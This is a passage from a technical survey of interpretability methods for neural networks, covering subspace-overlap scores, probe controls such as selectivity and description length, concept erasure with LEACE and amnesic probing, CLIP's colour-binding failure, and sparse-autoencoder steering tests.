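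Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, shows that a comparison with random subspaces can be misleading. In each of four domains, Nadaf gave the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and took the four main directions in which the representations differed. The average squared cosine between the domains' subspaces was 0.513, 657 times the value for random subspaces. But the overlap was even higher, at 0.801, when the contrast was in writing style.

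A score of 657 times chance therefore doesn't make the reckless-speaker contrast special. Nadaf also warns against concluding from the raw scores that style has the more important shared subspace, because formal and casual writing naturally differ in much the same way in medicine and in code. He instead measured how much of one shared subspace lies inside the other. The overlap was 0.182, which leaves about 82% of the reckless-speaker subspace outside the style subspace but is still more than 100 times chance.

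### Which results can be compared

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that "models represent concepts linearly" is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The measures above differ in the same way. Rotating the space preserves ordinary cosines, while any invertible linear map preserves causal cosines. A causal cosine of 0.1 in LLaMA-2 and an ordinary cosine of 0.1 in CLIP therefore measure different things.

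The scales differ too:

| Study | Score | Orthogonal | Unrelated random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, word pairs | Absolute causal cosine | 0 | About 0.01 |
| Gubian and colleagues | CRV, phones and speakers | 1 | Above 0.95 |
| Feucht and colleagues | Average cosine of principal angles | 0 | About 0.05 |
| Nadaf | Average squared cosine of principal angles | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Yan and colleagues | Average squared cosine of principal angles | 0 | 0.016 |

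Nadaf uses the same formula as Yan and colleagues, so the subspaces with a score of 0.513 share more of their directions than those with a score of 0.14. The scores still can't be compared as multiples of chance, because identical subspaces would score 1,280 times chance in Nadaf's setting but only 64 times chance in the smaller transformer that Yan and colleagues trained. Feucht and colleagues' averages are not squared, which makes the same overlap look larger. For example, two subspaces at 45 degrees throughout score 0.71 on their scale and 0.5 on the squared one.

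Two CRV scores from the same layer can have different chance levels. The averages for four Mandarin tones span only three directions, so removing them from phones takes away much less variance by chance than removing 35 speaker directions does.

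## Checks on what a linear probe shows

Cosines and probe accuracies both mean little without a chance level for comparison. A colour probe with 97% accuracy on balanced data shows that some linear rule separates the colours at that layer. But the probe might have learned random labels almost as easily, or done as well on an untrained network. The rule might also fail on shapes it wasn't trained on, and the network might not use colour at all.

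### Random labels

A probe with enough weights can memorize its training data. To measure how much memorizing goes on, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained each probe a second time on random labels. They used ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector, and probes that predicted the word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they drew one random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. If "dog" drew "preposition", it counted as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

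| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Even the linear probe memorized a lot. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a hidden layer raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3% but lowered selectivity from 6.6 to −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still prefer the more accurate probe there. (Their text gives 16.7 instead of 6.6, which is the figure from a different run.)

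In a grid of images, a combination of concept values takes the place of a word. The control task for the four-point grid is the one equal split that follows neither colour nor shape, with red squares and blue circles on one side. A linear probe gets at most 75% of this split right, compared with 100% for colour, so selectivity for colour is 25 points. On the tetrahedron $(a,\ b,\ ab)$, the probe gets 100% on the same control, so selectivity is 0. The control therefore distinguishes two representations that the cosine and the balanced probe could not.

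However, selectivity doesn't detect confounding. In the earlier dataset of red squares and blue circles, a colour probe scored 100% by using shape. If every image gets its own random label, a probe scores about 50% on new images, the same as guessing. The colour probe's selectivity is therefore about 50 points, even though it never uses colour.

Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same kind of linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a probe that prompts the language model for the tag. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether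 the probe alone is responsible for accuracy on a control task.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same random-tag design to part-of-speech data. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, presents selectivity as the standard baseline for probe accuracy.

A better design from the same month uses a control matched to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from step-by-step reasoning to predict whether transplanting a state would recover the right answer. Transplants of early states succeeded more often than those of late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels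 among the states at each position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the advantage averaged 0.284 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 in a Qwen model with 7 billion.

For images, this means shuffling the colour labels among images of the same shape. If the data contain only red squares and blue circles, the shuffle changes nothing, so the control also scores 100% and selectivity is 0, as it should be. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a probe that reads only shape scores 75% before and after the shuffle. This is the most useful of these controls for anyone who can't balance the data.

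### Untrained networks and description length

To test whether training produced the information a linear probe finds, researchers run the same probe on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and put an untrained network on top. A linear probe tagged the part of speech of 96.3% of words correctly from this network, against 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe does well on any network that preserves word identity. The gap was larger for grammatical dependencies, where the probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

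Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, wanted a score that shows such differences without a search for the right probe size. They replaced accuracy with the length of a message. Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% without a model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on, roughly doubling the amount of data each time. A label to which the current probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total is

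$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_n\mid x_n)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that becomes accurate after a few examples gives a short message. One that needs most of the dataset gives a long message, even if its final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov also tried a version that sends the probe's weights explicitly, and it led to the same conclusions.

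| ELMo representation | Tags | Accuracy | Message length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Real | 93.7% | 173 |
| Word vectors | Random | 96.3% | 302 |
| First layer | Real | 97.5% | 96 |
| First layer | Random | 91.9% | 515 |

Without any probe, the message would take more than 5,000 kilobits. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the message was much longer. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy was higher for the random tags eight times, but their message was never shorter. Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong in those cases. That is a little harsh, because a word determines its random tag but not its real one ("love" can be a noun or a verb). The accuracies are correct but don't measure how much data the probe needed.

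Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of part-of-speech data, probes scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Both this baseline and the one in the 2019 paper keep trained word vectors, so comparing a trained network with them shows only what the later layers learned. The untrained OpenCLIP network in the survey of image models had random weights throughout, so a comparison with it covers everything learned in training.

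None of this tests the probe on new combinations of shape and colour, because even an early batch from a balanced dataset in random order is likely to contain most of them. Sending the labels one combination at a time would lengthen the message whenever the probe had to relearn a colour for each shape, which would make description length much more relevant to disentanglement.

### The case for the strongest probe

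Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to holding the probe back in the first place. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a representation $R$ and a property $T$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R)\ \geq\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average loss, measured in the same units. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learned the task and a representation that encodes it. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalize memorization, since learning words is largely memorization, and they note that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table.

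Their definition implies that if a model gives every sentence a different representation, its representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, not of the model. In practice, the information they could extract from BERT, another language model, barely exceeded what they got from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For parts of speech, BERT yielded more information in only five of eleven languages, by less than 9%. For dependency labels, it yielded more in all eleven, by at most about 12%. They recommend that researchers define how easy information is to extract, but they don't propose a definition themselves.

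This seems right about information but of little help with disentanglement. Every invertible map preserves mutual information, so $(a,\ b)$, $(a+b,\ b)$ and the original pixels can all contain the same amount of information about colour. Disentanglement concerns how a network arranges information that the pixels already contained. Studying that arrangement involves limiting the probe, and a linear probe is a sensible limit where a linear layer comes next.

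### What the model's own classifier neglects

Probes on balanced data also come from research on misleading correlations. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied Waterbirds, a set of images in which landbirds mostly appear on land and waterbirds mostly on water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern. A ResNet-50 trained on them misclassifies many of the exceptions, which suggests that it learned to recognize the background instead of the bird.

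Kirichenko and colleagues froze the network and replaced its last layer with one trained on a small dataset in which all four combinations were equally common. The new layer is a linear probe trained on balanced data and used as the classifier. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and blond men are rare, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The original networks had already represented the bird and the hair colour well enough, but their last layers had given those features too little weight.

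In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used images with a digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. In training, both halves always agreed with the label. When tested on images whose halves disagreed, the network relied entirely on the digit and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A balanced probe on the same network still identified the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed clothing or another digit. But it identified photographs of cars and trucks well only if the network's training images had included some whose halves disagreed.

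Uselis and colleagues took their 2025 measure of decodability from this line of work. The measure is an upper estimate of what a classifier uses, because the network's last layer is one linear rule applied to the representation, while training a probe means searching all linear rules for the one that does best on balanced data. Apart from errors due to limited data, the probe can't do worse than the last layer, and it may do far better. This fits the middle phase of the image experiments, in which probes were perfect while the networks misclassified many new combinations.

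When a representation goes straight into a linear classifier, low probe accuracy for a concept can show that the network doesn't use it. This doesn't hold at earlier layers, because the rest of the network can extract information that no linear probe can detect.

Reweighting a network's features by training a new last layer is also a limited repair. When a picture's texture and outline suggested different objects, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified it by outline 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

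### Combinations the probe has not seen

The balanced probe is trained on examples of every pairing, so it can't show whether a rule learned on squares works on circles. Neuroscientists have a test for this. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys while the animals responded to four images. Each image appeared in two hidden contexts, making eight conditions. The context determined the correct response to each image and whether that response earned a reward, and it switched without warning.

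Bernardi and colleagues tested whether the neurons represented context in a general way by training a linear decoder on some conditions and testing it on the others. For instance, a decoder might be trained to identify context on trials with three of the images, then tested on trials with the fourth. Cross-condition generalization performance is the average accuracy over different choices of conditions. If it is high, they call the representation of that variable abstract.

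The parallelism score measures how consistently changing one variable moves the representation in the same direction when other variables differ. For colour and shape, it is the cosine between the vector from blue squares to red squares and the vector from blue circles to red circles. The score is 1 if both vectors point in the same direction. With more conditions, there are several ways to pair them, and the score uses the pairing with the highest average cosine.

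Parallelism compares vectors for the same concept at different values of the other concepts, whereas the other cosines in this report compare different concepts. A good parallelism score is therefore much less likely to arise by chance. Arbitrary codes have a mean absolute cosine near 0, which is ideal, but on a two-by-two grid their parallelism is also near 0, far from the ideal of 1.

Four small representations show how the measures come apart. In the "faint blue circle", the points are those of the original grid except that the blue circle sits at (0.5, −1) instead of (−1, −1), as if the network registered blue only weakly on circles. The last column counts how often a widest-margin colour probe, trained on three combinations, gets the fourth one right:

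| Representation | Balanced probe | Mean absolute cosine | Parallelism for colour | Missing combinations correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,\ b)$ | 100% | 0 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| $(a+b,\ b)$ | 100% | 0.71 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Faint blue circle | 100% | 0.35 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| $(a,\ b,\ ab)$ | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

In the faint blue circle example, a colour probe trained on all four combinations sets its boundary at 0.75 on the first coordinate, between the red points at 1 and the blue circle at 0.5. Without the blue circle, the training points are red at 1 and blue at −1, so the probe sets its boundary at 0 and misclassifies the blue circle as red. R² is 0.92 here, so even a high share of additive variance doesn't guarantee transfer. Parallelism is 1 even though the colour step is only a quarter as long for circles as for squares, because the score ignores step length.

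Uselis and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a probe that misclassifies an orange square until its training data include orange squares. Adding them corrects the error but hides the fault in the representation, and this approach would require collecting examples of every rare pairing.

The tetrahedron's score of 0 out of 4 is worse than guessing. When the blue circle is held out, the only circle in training is red, so whatever the probe learns about circles pushes its prediction towards red. A held-out accuracy of 50% on two colours may therefore be a sign of some transfer.

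Bernardi and colleagues found several variables in an abstract format at once in the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Linear classifiers could still decode many other groupings of the conditions from the same recordings, a property the researchers call high shattering dimensionality. Simulated neural networks showed the same combination. A representation can allow many groupings and still support transfer if its interaction is weaker than in the tetrahedron, which allows every grouping but fails every test of transfer. With the interaction halved, as in $(a,\ b,\ ab/2)$, a linear probe can still separate red squares and blue circles from the rest, and the colour probe gets all four missing combinations right. For points of the form $(a,\ b,\ c\,ab)$, transfer works as long as R² is above 0.8. Low selectivity on a control task therefore does not prove entanglement.

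It is harder to say whether abstract geometry causes better generalization. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022), pretraining made the representations of artificial networks more abstract, and the degree of abstraction affected how well the networks handled new combinations of tasks. This is closer to an experiment than the correlations in image models, but pretraining may also have changed the networks in other ways.

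### CLIP: readable in images and captions, lost between them

Kirichenko's networks made little use of a feature because training rewarded a shortcut. In CLIP, the image and text embeddings each retain which colour belongs to which shape, but this information is lost when the model compares them. When shown an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often rates "a blue square and an orange triangle" as highly as the correct caption. Many researchers concluded that its representations work like a bag of words, which lists the colours and shapes without recording how they pair up.

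Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested images and captions separately. For each kind of object they trained a linear probe to name its colour in scenes with two objects. The test scenes paired coloured objects in ways that were absent from training. They then asked CLIP to choose between each image's correct caption and one with the colours swapped:

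| Dataset | Probe on images | Probe on captions | CLIP's choice of caption | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

Random guessing picks the correct caption 50% of the time. For the probes, Koishigarina and colleagues put chance accuracy at 12% or 25%, depending on the number of colours. That baseline is too low, because a probe that detects red and blue in a scene, but not which object has which colour, is already right about half the time.

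As a stricter control, they trained new encoders to identify which colours were present without linking them to objects, and ran the same probes on those. The probes reached 66% on images and 85% on captions, so these encoders evidently kept some of the links without being trained to. CLIP's results should be compared with these baselines, which means 96% against 66% for images and 100% against 85% for captions. The images give the stronger evidence, at least with two objects. With more objects, accuracy on images fell from about 90% to around 60%, while accuracy on captions stayed above 80%.

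A little algebra shows how CLIP can lose what both sides contain. Let $\beta$ be 1 if the cube is red and the sphere blue, and −1 if the colours are the other way round. Write the image vector as $s+\beta b$ and the caption vector as $s'+\beta' b'$, where $\beta'$ describes the caption in the same way. The only term in their dot product that depends on whether the two agree is

$$\beta\beta'\,(b\cdot b')$$

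If $b$ and $b'$ are orthogonal, this is zero, and a swapped caption scores as well as the correct one. A probe on either side can still recover $\beta$ or $\beta'$ without error. Orthogonality is the problem here because the two directions represent the same thing and should align.

The repair supports this explanation. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied the caption vectors by one matrix, which they trained on correct and swapped captions. A matrix can't create information that the vectors lack, so the scores in the last column show that the original vectors already contained the links. With the matrix applied, the cosine between the weights of the image probes and those of the caption probes rose from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78, but CLIP became slightly worse at recognizing single objects.

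They suggest that CLIP never learned to align the two because its training seldom required it. Few web captions have a counterpart with the colours swapped, so a list of the things in the picture is usually enough to find the right caption.

### A protocol for probe results

The following measurements would make a probe result informative about whether a network represents two concepts separately. Apart from collecting the images, they take little effort because the network stays frozen.

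1. Build a test set in which every combination is equally common, from images that no probe has trained on. Where some combinations don't exist, report accuracy for each one that does.
2. Train one probe on all the combinations and another on a subset, with the same number of images, and test both on the combinations missing from the subset. The difference is the cost of a new pairing. Comparing accuracy on seen and unseen combinations instead would mix this cost with the fact that some combinations are harder than others.
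3. Change which combinations are missing and report the worst result next to the average. An average of 50% can consist of complete successes and complete failures, as it does for the faint blue circle.
4. Choose the penalty on the probe's weights with validation data that never include the test combinations.
5. Run the identical probes on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw input. If the pixels do as well, the network deserves no credit.
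6. Give each combination a random label to see how much the probe could memorize. For any property that the data leave unbalanced, shuffle the real labels among inputs that share it.
7. Work out what a probe could score with partial information, like the 50% for a scene with two colours, and use that as the floor instead of one divided by the number of classes.
8. Put the network's own accuracy on the same test images beside the probe's. If the probe is far ahead, the concept is available and the network isn't making full use of it. If the two agree, the network may still be relying on something else that goes along with the concept, and only changing the representation can settle that.

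## Steering and erasure tests of separation

Researchers test how a network uses the information a probe finds by adding a concept vector to the activations at an intermediate layer (steering) or removing a concept's subspace from them (erasure), then running the remaining layers. If the network keeps colour and shape separate, steering its representation of a blue square from blue to red should not change how it treats the shape, and erasing colour should leave squares as easy to recognize as before.

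### Erasure with probes

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed an erasure test for language models. The test removes a property such as part of speech from BERT's representation, passes the remainder to the layer that predicts words, and measures how much the predictions change. High probe accuracy for a property did not imply that the model used that property for its predictions.

The removal relied on probes. The researcher trains a linear probe for the concept, projects the representations onto the directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, then repeats the process on what remains. This works only if the probes' weights point along the concept, and Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that they may not, even under ideal conditions. In their setting, the concept and the network's main task occupy separate coordinates,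 and the concept's coordinates are enough to classify it perfectly. A maximum-margin probe for the concept still puts weight on the task coordinates if those coordinates also separate the concept's classes among the points closest to the boundary.

A variant of the four-point grid shows the damage. Let the first coordinate measure how red an image is and the second its shape, and suppose the red squares and blue circles in the training data happen to be faintly coloured:

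| Image | Representation | After removing the colour probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Red square (faint) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Red circle (vivid) | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Blue square (vivid) | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| Blue circle (faint) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The first coordinate alone separates the colours with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally has a margin of 1.41, so training selects it. Removing the probe's direction from the representations puts red squares and blue circles on the same point. A shape classifier that reads only the second coordinate, and never used colour, can no longer distinguish them. A researcher using amnesic probing would conclude from the drop in accuracy that the classifier had relied on colour. This happens even though all four combinations of colour and shape are equally common. The averaged vector for red is (2, 0), and removing that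 direction would have left the shape information intact.

To test the prediction, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept took only one value. The classifiers could not have used the concept, so erasing it should not have affected them. In one task, the classifier detected whether a sentence contained a number word, and the erased concept was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, at every degree of correlation between the two. In MultiNLI, the task was to detect contradictions, and the erased concept was the presence of negation words. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever the two were correlated at all.

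Kumar and colleagues also prove that repeated projection shrinks a representation towards zero, so the eventual collapse is less surprising than the early damage. When task and length labels agreed in 80% of the sentences, changing the length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points when its accuracy first dropped, which was more than before the erasure. The method had therefore made a clean classifier depend on the concept it was supposed to remove.

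### Erasure with averages

*LEACE* (2023) dispenses with the probe. If all the values of a concept have the same average representation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. LEACE therefore makes the averages equal, and among all affine edits that do so it changes the representations least. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the representations and $P$ for the perpendicular projection onto the concept's vectors after whitening, the edit is

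$$r(x)=x-\Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(x-\bar f)$$

The whitening matters when concepts overlap. In the earlier example $(a+b,\ b)$, where the colour and shape vectors have a cosine of 0.71, an ordinary projection deletes the whole first coordinate. This leaves $(0,\ b)$ and shortens the shape vector from 1.41 to 1. LEACE subtracts only $a$, which leaves $(b,\ b)$. It can therefore erase one of two overlapping concepts without changing the other's vector, provided the data are balanced. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to the ordinary projection when the data have mean zero and the same variance in every direction.

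The method is even simpler when the label of each input is known at the time of the edit. It subtracts the concept vector for red from every red image.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) stresses that the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. The tetrahedron $(a,\ b,\ ab)$ is an extreme case. Erasing colour leaves $(b,\ ab)$, in which red and blue images have the same average. But multiplying the two remaining numbers gives $a$ again, and later layers of a network could do this multiplication.

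### Inside and outside a subspace

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, combine probing and erasure into four scores. They split the representation into a concept's subspace and what remains after erasing it, then train linear probes on both parts. For a gender subspace, with profession as the other concept, the scores are:

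| Score | What the probe measures | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for gender inside the subspace | Same as in the full representation |
| Leakage | Accuracy for gender after erasure | Same as always guessing the commonest value |
| Purity | Error rate for profession inside the subspace | Same as always guessing the commonest value |
| Interference | Error rate for profession after erasure | Same as in the full representation |

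They estimate the subspace on one part of the data, train the probes on a second and test on a third. Many earlier erasure studies used the same data for the subspace and the probes, which hides any failure to generalize.

The first experiment used BERT's representations of short biographies, labelled with two genders and 28 professions. Naowarat and colleagues compared subspaces spanned by a probe's weights with subspaces from LEACE (all figures are percentages):

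| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, probe weights | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, probe weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

After the gender probe's direction was removed from BERT's representations, a new probe still identified gender 98.7% of the time. BERT stores gender redundantly, so a probe's weights give only one of many directions from which gender can be read. The cosine between two probes' weights therefore compares two somewhat arbitrary directions.

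Erasing gender hardly affected accuracy on profession, but erasing profession with LEACE lowered accuracy on gender from 99.1% to 84.9%. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that the two LEACE subspaces overlap, and that the gender subspace is too small to reveal the overlap. Correlation between gender and profession may also contribute, since some professions in real biographies are mostly male and others mostly female, but the scores can't isolate its effect.

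Making the averages of all professions equal then forces LEACE to remove part of the difference between genders, whatever the model's geometry.

The second experiment used HuBERT, a speech model with 768 dimensions, to test whether phones and speakers occupy separate subspaces. The 39 phones separated fairly cleanly. Their LEACE subspace retained 82.6% accuracy out of a possible 87.8%, and erasing it lowered phone accuracy to 29.6% while barely affecting speaker accuracy. Speakers were harder to isolate, since a subspace estimated from 40 speakers retained only 48.9% accuracy on 40 new ones, out of a possible 79.9%, and erasing it still left 54.4%. LEACE guarantees erasure only on the data used to estimate the subspace, and when Naowarat and colleagues used the same data for the subspace and the probes, accuracy after erasure fell to 2.7%, which is chance level.

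Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers and letting it grow improved containment, at a price:

| Dimensions in the speaker subspace | Speaker accuracy inside | Speaker accuracy after erasure | Phone accuracy inside | Phone accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 11.0% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 15.4% | 26.5% | 86.8% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 69.8% | 82.9% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 86.1% | 63.4% |

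In a 500-dimensional representation, a probe can read phones quite well from the speaker subspace and even better from the 268 dimensions outside it. Low interference therefore doesn't show that two subspaces have nothing in common. Low interference is also easy to achieve, since erasing 40 random dimensions leaves phone accuracy at 87.6% too.

The same experiment qualifies the earlier reports that phone and speaker representations are nearly orthogonal, which relied on averaged vectors. A probe using only the 40 directions of the speaker averages still identified 61.3% of phones, slightly more than a probe using 40 random directions (57.7%). A probe can amplify small components that a variance-based measure misses.

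### Imposed orthogonality

If overlapping vectors cause side effects, an engineer might simply push them apart. Erogullari and colleagues tried this on CelebA, whose photographs of celebrities carry labels for 40 attributes. The cosines between the attributes' vectors closely followed how often the attributes occur together. Beards, mustaches and neckties fell into one block, and makeup, lipstick and earrings into another. The researchers then adjusted all the vectors at once to minimize

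$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2$$

The rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1. The first term fits each vector to its own labels, and the second adds up the squared cosines between different concepts. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to orthogonality.

The orthogonality score (one minus the average absolute cosine) came close to its maximum of 1 within 300 passes over the data in two image classifiers, on CelebA and on a synthetic set of birds. To check how well the vectors still detected their attributes, Erogullari and colleagues measured the probability that an image with an attribute scores higher along that attribute's vector than an image without it. The average probability fell only slightly. It rose a little with a moderate $\alpha$ and dropped sharply with a very large one. Among individual attributes, "pale skin" gained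 the most and "young" lost the most.

The adjusted vectors also gave cleaner edits. In an image generator, adding the original necktie vector to a face added a mustache and eyeglasses, while the adjusted vector added a necktie without them. That result comes from a few example pictures, but a second test used whole test sets. The researchers printed a timestamp on 40% of the blond training images and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to associate timestamps with blond hair. A white box appeared on half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Erasing the original timestamp vector slightly improved accuracy on images with timestamps but reduced it on clean images. When the adjusted vector was erased instead, the classifier did well on both.

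The researchers adjusted only their own vectors and kept the network frozen, so none of this is evidence about the network. When a layer has many more dimensions than there are concepts, the loss can make almost any set of vectors orthogonal. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest exception, three independent concepts in a plane. Whether the adjustment helps depends on what caused the overlap, and two small cases with the same kind of overlap have opposite outcomes.

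In the first case the network represents an image as $(a,\ b)$, but $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.5 in the data, so the estimated vectors are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Pushing them apart equally until they are perpendicular gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the true axes. The timestamps and boxes, which the researchers had correlated on purpose, resemble this case.

In the second case the data are balanced and the network represents an image as $(a+b,\ b)$. The estimated colour vector, (1, 0), is already right, because adding it changes only $a$. Pushing the vectors apart turns it into (0.92, −0.38). Adding that vector raises $a$ by 1.31 and lowers $b$ by 0.38, so an edit meant to make an image redder also makes it less square. The accuracy check would not catch this mistake, because the adjusted vector separates the colours better. Red circles and blue squares tie along the original vector, while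 every red image scores higher than every blue one along the adjusted vector.

Balancing the data fixes the first case without harming the second. Steering experiments on language models also suggest that making concept vectors orthogonal is not enough to separate the concepts. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) applied soft and strict orthogonalization to vectors for the Big Five personality traits in two language models. Later work cites the result as showing that the traits still interfere.

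### Separate features with shared effects

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that look separate can be changed separately. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar that sets the values of four concepts in each sentence: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They could also control how often two values occurred together, usually science and positive sentiment. The test set was another 1,007 sentences without such correlations. The language models were Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, both frozen.

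Mueller and colleagues compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a representation as a longer list of numbers, called features, while keeping many of them at zero. Each feature has its own direction, and the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, approximates the original representation. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept without anyone supplying labels. The study included ReLU autoencoders, which penalize the total size of the features, Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the largest features, and sparse shift autoencoders, which train on the differences between pairs of sentences.

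The concepts looked separate by the usual measures. Each probe was almost perfect on its own concept and at chance on the others. The researchers evaluated the autoencoders with the DCI scores and a score for how easily simple probes can recover a concept. Disentanglement was high, meaning that most features responded to one concept, and informativeness and ease of recovery were also high. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over several features, and it took about ten of them to approach the accuracy of a full probe. Correlations in the training data did little harm to probes unless the correlation exceeded 0.5, and the shift autoencoders worked even when it was complete.

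For the steering test, the researchers found the feature that correlated best with each concept value, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and let the model continue from the altered representation. Probes on the final layer then measured the change in the log odds of every concept value. Write $\Delta_{i\to j}$ for the change in value $j$ after steering the feature for value $i$. The two scores are

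$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{i\to i}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{i\to j}|},\qquad \text{independence}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{i\to i}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{j\to i}|}$$

where the sums run over the values of the other concepts. Selectivity is high if a feature changes little besides its own concept, and independence is high if few other features change that concept. Because low completeness was the only weakness so far, Mueller and colleagues expected that any failures would consist of weak effects on the target. These are the average scores when the correlation in the training data was 0.1:

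| Autoencoder | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

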